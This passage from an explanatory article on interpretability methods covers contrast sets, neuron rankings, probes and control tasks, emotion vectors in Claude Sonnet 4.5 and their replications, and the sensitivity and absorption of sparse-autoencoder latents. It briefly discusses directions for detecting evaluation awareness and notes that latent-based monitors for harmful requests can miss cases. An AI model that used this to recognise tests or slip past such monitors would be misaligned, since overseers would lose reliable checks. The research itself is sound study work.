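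The wording of the ordinary prompts could also reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, Noël correlated model size with how well the direction separated test prompts from real ones. The correlation was +0.94 with one wording of the ordinary prompts and −0.82 with another, although the evaluation wording stayed the same. Averaging over many wordings helped, but adding more tasks barely did, because a single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly. For the Colorado search, this suggests that using ten different kinds of contrast would help more than using a thousand recipes.

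### Where to record

For a single word, the researcher can record activations at the word itself or at a later token. A phrase spread over several tokens is harder. Gurnee and colleagues mention evidence that, when a model recalls a fact about someone, MLP neurons matter most at the last token of the name. If the relevant token is unknown, a researcher can take the average or the maximum activation over the whole phrase, but this loses detail. For example, after averaging over French sentences, a neuron that responds to French nouns looks much like one that responds to French in general.

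Researchers usually choose the layer by trying several and keeping the one that works best, which adds another way for chance to affect the result. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eight emotions at every layer of two small Qwen2.5 models and tested them on two datasets, one from a different source than the training texts. To limit the role of chance, they based each layer's score on the dataset where it did worse and averaged results over neighbouring layers. They chose layer 14 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger before testing whether the directions predicted positive and negative sentiment, so the results of that test could not influence the choice.

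### Four ways to rank units

The difference of means is easy to compute but favours neurons with a large range. A neuron whose activations swing between −50 and 50 can show a difference of 4 by chance, while for one that stays between 0 and 5 the same difference is considerable. The standardised difference corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread within each set:

standardised difference = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

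Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages for the positive and contrast texts, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. Neuron A has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets, so its score is 4 / 0.5 = 8. Neuron B varies so much within each set that its score is only 0.53.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen contrast text, with ties counting as half. Four texts on each side make 16 pairs. For A, the Colorado sentence is higher in all 16, which gives an AUROC of 1. For B, the total is 10 out of 16, or 0.625. For C, it is 8 out of 16, or 0.5, the value expected by chance. An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the neuron's activation is reliably lower when the concept is present. Gated neurons can have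 large negative activations, so it is worth checking them for AUROCs near 0.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about which set a text came from. With equal numbers of positive and contrast texts, that uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If "firing" means an activation above 3, knowing whether A fires removes the full bit. B fires on two Colorado sentences and one recipe, which removes about 0.05 bits. C fires on every text and removes none.

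| Neuron | Difference of means | Standardised difference | AUROC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.25 | 0.53 | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four measures rank these neurons in the same order, but they can disagree about others. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on every Colorado sentence and of either 0 or 6, equally often, on everything else. Its difference of means is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, so neither measure detects the relationship. But if the researcher sorts its activations into low, middle and high, the mutual information is a full bit, because only Colorado sentences produce the middle value. However, mutual information depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries, and estimating it well takes more texts.

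### Probes limited to a few units

Ranking units one at a time can miss a concept that is spread over several of them. A probe avoids this by learning a weight for every unit, but with thousands of weights it does not say which units matter. Gurnee and colleagues used a compromise called a sparse probe, which may use at most k units. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

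The vector a holds the activations, and all but k of the weights in w are zero. With k = 1, the probe picks out a single neuron. As k increases, it becomes impossible to try every combination, since a layer of 14,336 neurons contains about 5 × 10¹⁸ sets of five. The researchers therefore started with the neurons that had the largest differences of means. For small k, they used an algorithm that finds the best set among these candidates. For larger k, they repeatedly retrained the probe, each time dropping the neurons with the smallest weights.

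"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In early layers, many neurons seemed to detect a compound such as "social security" but not its two words in other combinations. On a larger body of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, as superposition would predict. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go.

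A better score for several neurons than for one doesn't prove superposition, though. The researchers give the example of a feature for athletes, which could be spread over polysemantic neurons. Alternatively, each sport could have its own neuron, and a probe would need several neurons to cover all athletes. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish these two possibilities, because the separate sport neurons would fire one at a time. This check isn't enough for a concept like "living female soccer player", which a model could build from three ordinary features.

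The researchers found neurons that fired for the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged the activations for each token over more text, most of these neurons turned out to respond to the sport as a whole, and the "hockey player" neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. Another neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the neuron's firings that fall on titles) and recall (the share of titles on which it fires), so it is high only if both are. But in the raw counts, less than half of the neuron's activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were so rare in the random contrast texts that they hardly affected the score.

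This work is now more than three years old, and the models were small by current standards. Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders could propose candidate directions without any labelled texts, so researchers no longer had to think of the concept first. Studies that start from a concept now often skip the sparse probe and use the difference of means as a direction. Researchers have also recently returned to single neurons, for instance Arora and colleagues in their work on subject-verb agreement. All of these methods have the same problems with contrast sets.

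### When the probe learns the task itself

The main objection to probes is that they can learn a task the network doesn't perform. Suppose a network treats Denver, Boulder and Aspen as three unrelated towns. A probe trained on enough labelled examples could learn that all three belong to Colorado, and would detect "Colorado" in the network's activations even though the network itself doesn't represent it.

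In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They call predicting the random tags a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

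| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task. The one with 1,000 hidden units is also almost as good at memorising nonsense, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training and is commonly used to prevent memorisation, did not reliably help.

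Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also mislead. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe can label many parts of speech correctly by memorising words.

Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. This objection is fair because the tags depend on which word is present, and the activations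 contain that information. A high control score may therefore partly reflect how easily the word can be read from the activations, which is a property of the network.

Current versions adapt the control to whatever shortcut seems most likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an internal state would recover the right answer when copied into another run of the model. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they were using more than position. The average AUROC margin was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

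A difference of means has much less capacity to memorise than a trained probe, but it can still pick up the wrong property. Noël found that the test prompts and real prompts used to score evaluation-awareness directions also differed greatly in surface form. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. A useful control in such cases is to score a meaningless direction on the same texts.

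Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two further problems with neuron rankings. One is that researchers often use the same probe to rank neurons and to test the ranking, by measuring how well the probe does with only the top neurons. A high score may therefore reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. Antverg and Belinkov swapped rankings and probes across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual model. In about half of them, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another probe did with its own best ranking.

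The second problem is that a neuron can contain information the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations of the top neurons from three rankings and measured how the model's word predictions shifted. A simple difference of means most often selected neurons the model relied on, although it was not the best of the three rankings for training probes. So a researcher who wants to know what the network uses has some reason to prefer the simplest measure, and good reason not to choose a ranking by probe accuracy.

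### From a ranking to a direction

A researcher can also keep all the differences, instead of ranking the units and discarding most of them, and use the differences as the weights of a direction. For the Colorado sentences and the recipes, the direction over neurons A, B and C is (4, 2.25, 0). On "Her sister teaches in Colorado." the neurons' activations are (5, 0, 6), so the direction's activation is 20. On "Leave the dough in the freezer." they are (0, 9, 6), so the direction's activation is 20.25. The recipe scores higher because the direction gives weight to B, which responds to cold.

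One remedy is to find out how activations vary in texts that have nothing to do with the concept, and to remove that variation from the direction. If neutral texts vary mainly along p = (0, 1, 0), the correction to a direction v is:

v′ = v − (v·p)p

Here v·p is 2.25, so the corrected direction is (4, 0, 0). The Colorado sentence still scores 20 and the freezer sentence now scores 0. The correction would also remove any real information about Colorado that lay along p.

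### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method on a large scale to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "sad" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote short stories in which a character experienced that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. This produced 205,200 stories across all the words. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion.

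The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream. Within each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. Finally, they found the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral transcripts, enough to account for half of the variance, and removed those directions from each result. They call the 171 resulting directions emotion vectors. Most of the analysis uses a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

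The contrast set for each emotion is in effect the stories about all the other emotions, on the same 100 topics. This set is closer to the Utah sentences than to the recipes. Anything the stories share, such as their topics or being fiction, should largely cancel out. Whatever all emotions have in common should largely cancel out too, so the vector for "afraid" represents how fear differs from the average emotion.

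The researchers first checked the vectors on a large collection of documents not used to create them. The passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the corresponding emotion. The vectors also tended to promote related words in the model's output. For example, the "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt".

The researchers then used 12 user messages that each implied an emotion without naming it. In one, meant to evoke "desperate", the user had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The researchers measured the emotion vectors' activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out, but "loving" was active for all 12 messages, which the researchers connect with the model's tendency to reply with empathy. So an emotion vector at this position can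 reflect the model's upcoming reply as well as the user's state.

A third check used templates in which only a number changed. In one, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activation of the "afraid" vector increased and that of "calm" fell, according to Anthropic's summary of its study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). A vector that merely detected emotional vocabulary would not have changed with the dose. In a related example, 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg produced no clear difference in early layers. The "terrified" vector responded to the larger dose only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. This is strong evidence that the vectors track what a text means, though it comes from a small number of templates.

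The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in every possible pair and order, and used the 4,032 choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74).

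These correlations could have a common cause, so Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. They steered half of the activities and left the rest alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of the time. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely matched the earlier correlation between the vector and the model's preferences (r = 0.85). Steering with these vectors can therefore change the model's stated choices. The researchers stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

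In one experiment, the researchers tried and failed to find a direction for the emotion a character has throughout a conversation, including when the character hides it. They trained a classifier on dialogues covering 15 emotions. On dialogues held back from training, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its activations were very low, and the examples that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Texts held back from the same source share those quirks, so the final check in the procedure is much stronger if it also includes texts from other sources.

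### Replications on open models

Anthropic released neither the stories nor the code, so other researchers have had to rebuild the method from its description. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) is the closest attempt to repeat the behavioural tests. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the same number of emotions and stories as Anthropic. The intended emotion ranked first for 9 of the 12 implied-emotion messages, and 19 of 24 trends in the number templates went in the expected direction.

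Steering was less successful, with only 3 of 35 vectors shifting preferences as expected. The correlation between a vector's link to preferences and its steering effect was −0.962, nearly perfect but in the wrong direction. Hong attributes this to positive emotions lowering the scores of unsafe and unpleasant activities by more than they raised the others. The shifts were also tiny. "Content", the positive example, changed scores by −4.6 points and "hostile" by +0.7, in a model whose category averages spanned about 690 points. A contentment vector that makes activities slightly less attractive on average does not support the original interpretation. Hong regards the strong correlation as evidence of a robust causal structure, but the result is better read as a failure to replicate the steering effect in a smaller model.

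Other replications looked at how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, the main axis along which the 171 vectors differ correlated with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is (r = 0.81). A second axis correlated with arousal, or intensity (r = 0.66). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. The correlation was 0.72 for valence. It was 0.67 for arousal, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

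The valence result is less impressive than it sounds because much of the arrangement comes from which words appear in stories about each emotion. Hollowell repeated the analysis using only the embeddings of the words in the stories, before any layer had processed them, and still got a correlation of 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treat the arrangement as a sanity check. The Tylenol templates are better evidence, since word choice can't explain their results.

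Hollowell also looked at the token with the strongest activation for each vector across 47,274 documents. For 52.6% of the vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. The wider passages usually did fit the emotion, although the strongest passages for "desperate" and "surprised" both included a patent for a combustion engine. Whole passages are therefore a better basis for judging an emotion vector than its strongest token. On the 12 implied-emotion messages, the intended vector never ranked first, but Hollowell had recorded activations at the end of the user's message, a position that also gave weaker results in the original study. Adjusting each vector for its typical level improved the results, but Hollowell introduced that adjustment after seeing the failure and does not count it as a finding.

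van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by each. Valence correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal depended on who had written the stories: it reached 0.45 with Gemma's but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model was reading them. The best layer also varied. In Apertus, valence emerged only in the second half of the network. In Gemma it peaked before the halfway point, and with Apertus's stories it had almost vanished by layer 18 of 42. A researcher who copied the original choice of a layer two thirds of the way through would have missed most of it.

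Results also depend on whether the model is reading or writing when the researcher records it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that vectors recorded during writing were more distinct from one another than those recorded during reading in all seven comparable cases. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) argues that reporting whether the model was reading or writing still isn't enough to make studies comparable. Jeong recorded the same models during writing in both conditions and changed only eight settings that papers often leave out, such as the number of samples, the token position and the layer. The two versions barely agreed on which emotions are similar, with correlations of 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B.

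Khan and colleagues tested whether two Qwen2.5 models use emotion directions to judge sentiment, a task that seems to need them. The models barely depended on these directions, even though the directions contain most of what a probe needs for the task. Probes with access only to the eight emotion directions could tell positive from negative tweets 89% and 91% of the time. Removing those directions from the activations reduced the models' own accuracy by just 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions did, after adjusting for the size of the change. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models, too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

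## Testing whether the pattern fires for the concept and for nothing else

The Colorado search left one good candidate, neuron D, which was active on the sentences about Colorado but not on the recipes or the sentences about Utah. Twelve sentences are enough to suggest a label but are weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on other text. The neuron may also respond to Austrian ski resorts, and it may miss Colorado in a Spanish text or a postal address. To find out, a researcher has to take a large sample of ordinary text and count how often the neuron fires when the concept is absent and how often it fails to fire when the concept is present.

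### Specificity, sensitivity and base rates

Specificity is another name for precision, the share of a pattern's firings in which the concept is present. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of the concept's occurrences in which the pattern fires. Suppose a researcher checks neuron D on 100,000 tokens, 200 of which refer to Colorado:

| | Colorado | Not Colorado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
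| Fires | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Silent | 80 | 99,770 | 99,850 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The specificity is 120/150, or 80%, and the sensitivity is 120/200, or 60%. Either can be high while the other is low. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. A pattern that fired on every token would have a sensitivity of 100% but would not distinguish the concept from anything else.

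In medical statistics, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent here is the share of non-Colorado tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire, which is 99,770/99,800, or 99.97%. That figure is very high even though one firing in five is on a non-Colorado token. Doctors call the 80% figure the positive predictive value.

Both measures depend on the firing threshold. With invented counts for two other thresholds, the same neuron might give:

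| Threshold | Firings on Colorado | Other firings | Specificity | Sensitivity | Medical specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 820 | 18% | 90% | 99.2% |
| Middle | 120 | 30 | 80% | 60% | 99.97% |
| High | 60 | 2 | 97% | 30% | 99.998% |

Raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity, because it only removes firings. It usually increases specificity, but would reduce it if the pattern fired most strongly on inputs without the concept.

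The rarity of the concept matters just as much. If b is the share of tokens with the concept (its base rate), s is the sensitivity and f is the share of other tokens on which the pattern fires, then:

specificity = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

At the middle threshold, b is 0.002, s is 0.6 and f is about 0.0003, which gives the 80% specificity above. If Colorado were ten times rarer and s and f stayed the same, the specificity would be only 29%. In a test set with equal numbers of Colorado and other tokens, it would be 99.95%. A balanced test set can therefore make a pattern look far more specific than it is in ordinary text, and a specificity figure means little without the base rate.

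Easy comparisons also hide differences between patterns. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, scored ten neurons from the image model CLIP on how well their activations separated images of a concept from other images. He had picked all ten for being selective, and they all scored about 1.00, so the measure could not rank them.

### The Arabic-script feature

The most complete early test of a single pattern comes from Bricken and colleagues, who studied a latent for Arabic script in their one-layer transformer. They chose this concept partly because a computer can recognise it without help. Each script has its own ranges of character codes, so the researchers could build an independent detector that scores every token by how much likelier it is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole:

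score = log( P(token | Arabic script) / P(token) )

Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, about 620 times its base rate. This share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so weak activations are still informative about the script.

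The latent does less well on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different latent, also specific to Arabic script, fired in exactly those places. The main latent also misses tokens because many Arabic characters are split into two, and it typically fires only on the second. Another latent fires on the first. The model's activations therefore contain information about the script at these points, but someone who looked only at the main latent would conclude that the text there was not Arabic.

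Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's classification. Correlation combines both kinds of error in one number. For a rare concept and a pattern that is either on or off, it is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so neuron D at the middle threshold would have a correlation of √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.69. The 0.74 also depends on how strongly the latent fires, so sensitivity can't be calculated from it.

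Bricken and colleagues then checked whether the latent affects the model's output. When they set its activation to zero throughout a short Arabic passage, the model got worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop, which other scripts share. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed activation, the model generated text that fitted the label.

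The researchers ran two further tests to learn where the latent came from. They found that no single neuron was equivalent to it. The neuron whose activations matched most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also trained a second transformer from a different random seed, gave it its own dictionary, and found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first latent's.

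The researchers ran the same tests on a latent for DNA sequences, which appear in text as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T.

| Test | Arabic script | DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activations | 98% on Arabic script above 5 | All 10 sampled examples above 6 were DNA |
| Correlation with the detector | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Known gaps | "al-"; first halves of split characters | First few tokens of a sequence |
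| Tokens it makes likelier | Arabic characters and parts of them | Combinations such as AGT and GCC |
| Closest neuron | Mixed non-English languages | Mostly fires on other things |
| Best match in the second model | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The DNA results show that the detector can be wrong when it disagrees with the latent. The detector accepted only unbroken strings of the four letters, so it failed on "TGG AGT", which contains a space. When Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements, the latent was right in all but two. Detector errors are probably also the main reason that the correlation is only 0.38 for a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. That detector also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have a latent of their own.

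These tests are still a good template, but the researchers acknowledge that they picked latents that were easy to analyse. A list of character codes can define Arabic script, but nothing comparable exists for text about fantasy games, one of their examples of a harder concept.

### Concepts without a detector

For concepts like that, researchers now usually ask a language model to judge how well the label fits. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They showed Claude 3 Opus about 1,000 pieces of text on which a latent was active, together with the proposed label, and asked it to rate the fit from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). For the four latents they examined most closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the texts with the strongest activations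 fitted the labels very well, and those with weaker activations fitted less well.

A rating of this kind covers only the text on which the latent fires, and a judge may accept a label that is slightly wrong. A stricter test uses inputs for which rival labels predict different results. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. But it fired on a division by zero and on a negative number where a function needed a positive one, so "typos in code" was too narrow. The researchers concluded that the latent responds to a broad variety of errors in code, and added that they had not shown that it covers all of them.

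Each of these probes used one short piece of text and could have proved the current label wrong, which a thousand more examples of misspelt Python variables would not have done.

### What weak activations mean

As in the Arabic results, a latent's strong activations often fit the concept while its weak ones are mixed. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples from a model that sorts news stories. One latent activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, and its weaker activations seem to be on text about international conflict more broadly. Another activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on text about other spacecraft and some text unrelated to spacecraft.

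Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations. They have different consequences for the label, and each makes a prediction that a researcher can check:

| Explanation | What the weak activations should look like | Consequence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| The strength expresses confidence | Texts where the concept may or may not be present | It stands |
| The pattern covers related ideas, with the concept at the centre | Things that resemble the concept | It needs widening |
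| Other features interfere, or the dictionary is imperfect | No consistent theme | It holds only above a threshold |
| The label is wrong | A theme that a rival label shares with the strong activations | It needs replacing |

The label "international conflict, especially nuclear weapons" would cover both ends of the first latent's range. No similar change of label would work for the Space Shuttle latent, where the most likely explanation seems to be some noise.

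The weakest activations can arguably be ignored. Templeton and colleagues observe that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstructions much worse. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model most. In a one-layer transformer, this follows almost directly from the mathematics, because a latent's effect on the output scores is nearly proportional to its activation. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive argument.

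Weak activations can also matter when there are many of them. If a latent fires 50 times at 8 and 1,000 times at 0.5, the strong activations add up to 400 and the weak ones to 500. Bricken and colleagues checked this for the Arabic latent by weighting each firing by its strength, and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. A label based only on the top examples can badly misdescribe a pattern. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone examines the lower part of their activation range. For their own ratings, they divided each range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them.

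### Measuring what a pattern misses

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity. A researcher can measure specificity by reading the text on which the pattern fired, but measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of the concept's instances, including those on which the pattern did not fire. For a rare concept, these are scattered through millions of tokens. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of sensitivity. They ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active in each.

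*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a way to test thousands of latents. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write 10 similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. The researchers did not give the model a label for the latent, so that a bad label could not lower the score. In early trials, adding automatically written labels made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

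They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for the model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but among 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. The language model may have written poor imitations, so human annotators compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a latent with ones that had succeeded, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the successful passages, close to the 83% for passages that had activated the latent.

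The true share of insensitive latents could be higher or lower. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents at random but had to drop about four fifths of them, because they fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened passages. The remaining latents are probably simpler than average.

### Feature absorption

Some of these misses come from feature absorption, in which a narrower latent fires in place of a broader one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reproduced it in *A is for Absorption* with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one perfect latent for each. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The autoencoder learned a latent that fired for the common feature except when the rarer one was also present. That latent never fired without the common feature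 (100% specificity), but it fired on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contained it (80% sensitivity).

The penalty for active latents favours this arrangement because a specific latent whose direction also includes the general feature can represent both features on its own.

The latent that fires for words starting with S but misses "short" comes from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and had an F1 score of 0.81. The model can spell "short", so Chanin and colleagues examined the latent for that word. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Doing so had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards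 "starts with S". They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested.

This limits what a label can mean. For the label "words starting with S", the evidence supports only the claim that when the latent fires, the word probably starts with S, not that the latent fires on every such word. Someone who uses a latent to monitor a model, for instance to catch harmful requests, therefore can't conclude that the concept is absent when the latent doesn't fire. Similarly, the Arabic latent doesn't fire on "al-", where a narrower latent fires instead.

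Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, dispute the idea that absorption always involves a general concept and a special case of it. In one dictionary, the latent for S missed 682 words and word pieces that begin with the letter. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Almost all the latents that took over from a letter latent overlapped with it in this way, and half of what they fired on began with another letter. On this account, the latents divide the vocabulary in ways that don't match the alphabet, and the gaps appear only when someone tries to match latents to letters.

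### How the number of active latents affects misses

Letting more of an autoencoder's latents fire at once might reduce absorption, and Chanin and colleagues found some support for this. Letter latents tended to be specific but insensitive in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and sensitive but not specific in those with many.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each token. They found that raising k can make latents miss more often. They defined sensitivity as the chance that a latent active on a text is still active on a paraphrase, and varied k and dictionary size separately in GPT-2. For rarely active latents, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstructions improved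 as k grew, so a researcher who chose an autoencoder by reconstruction accuracy would have picked the one with the lowest sensitivity.

This happens because only the k latents with the highest scores are active. If k is 3 and the top four scores are 5, 3.1, 1.02 and 1.00, a rewording that lowers the third score to 0.99 makes that latent drop out, though its score has hardly changed. With a larger k, the cutoff falls among lower scores, where many latents are nearly tied. In the experiments, the share of texts with an almost exact tie at the cutoff rose from 10% to 54% as k went from 32 to 128. Active latents closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

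The two results are compatible because they use different measures. A larger budget lets a letter latent fire on more of the words it should cover. It also adds many borderline firings, the ones that disappear when the wording changes. Some of these losses may be correct, since a latent that tracks a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word.

### Three strengths of "learning a concept"

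Zhang and colleagues set out to define what it would take for a pattern to match a concept. They treat a concept as a set, namely all the inputs to which it applies, and compare it with the set of inputs on which the pattern fires. This gives three standards:

- Detection requires the pattern to fire on every example of the concept. It may fire on other things too, so this amounts to perfect sensitivity.
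- Separation also requires it to stay silent on everything else in the data, which adds perfect specificity.
- Approximation requires the two sets to match beyond the data as well, up to a stated error, so that the pattern would also behave correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

Most published evidence for a label concerns the first two, and only on the texts tested. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a standard autoencoder, even separation may be impossible with one latent. The latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can't isolate a concept whose examples are surrounded by other things. Several latents can do so if the researcher counts the concept as present only when all of them fire. On artificial data of this kind, the F1 score rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven.

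They then looked for letters of the alphabet in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. This latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it tracked a B near the start. A rule describing when that latent fires scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Both tests used new tokens, but only the second covered everything the latent might respond to.

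### Concepts that people have already marked

Researchers can test latents against concepts that people have marked by hand in image datasets. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Because splitting can spread one concept over several latents, they matched each annotated attribute to a small group of latents. They picked the best latent, set aside the images it covered, picked the best one for the remaining images, and continued until the F1 score stopped improving.

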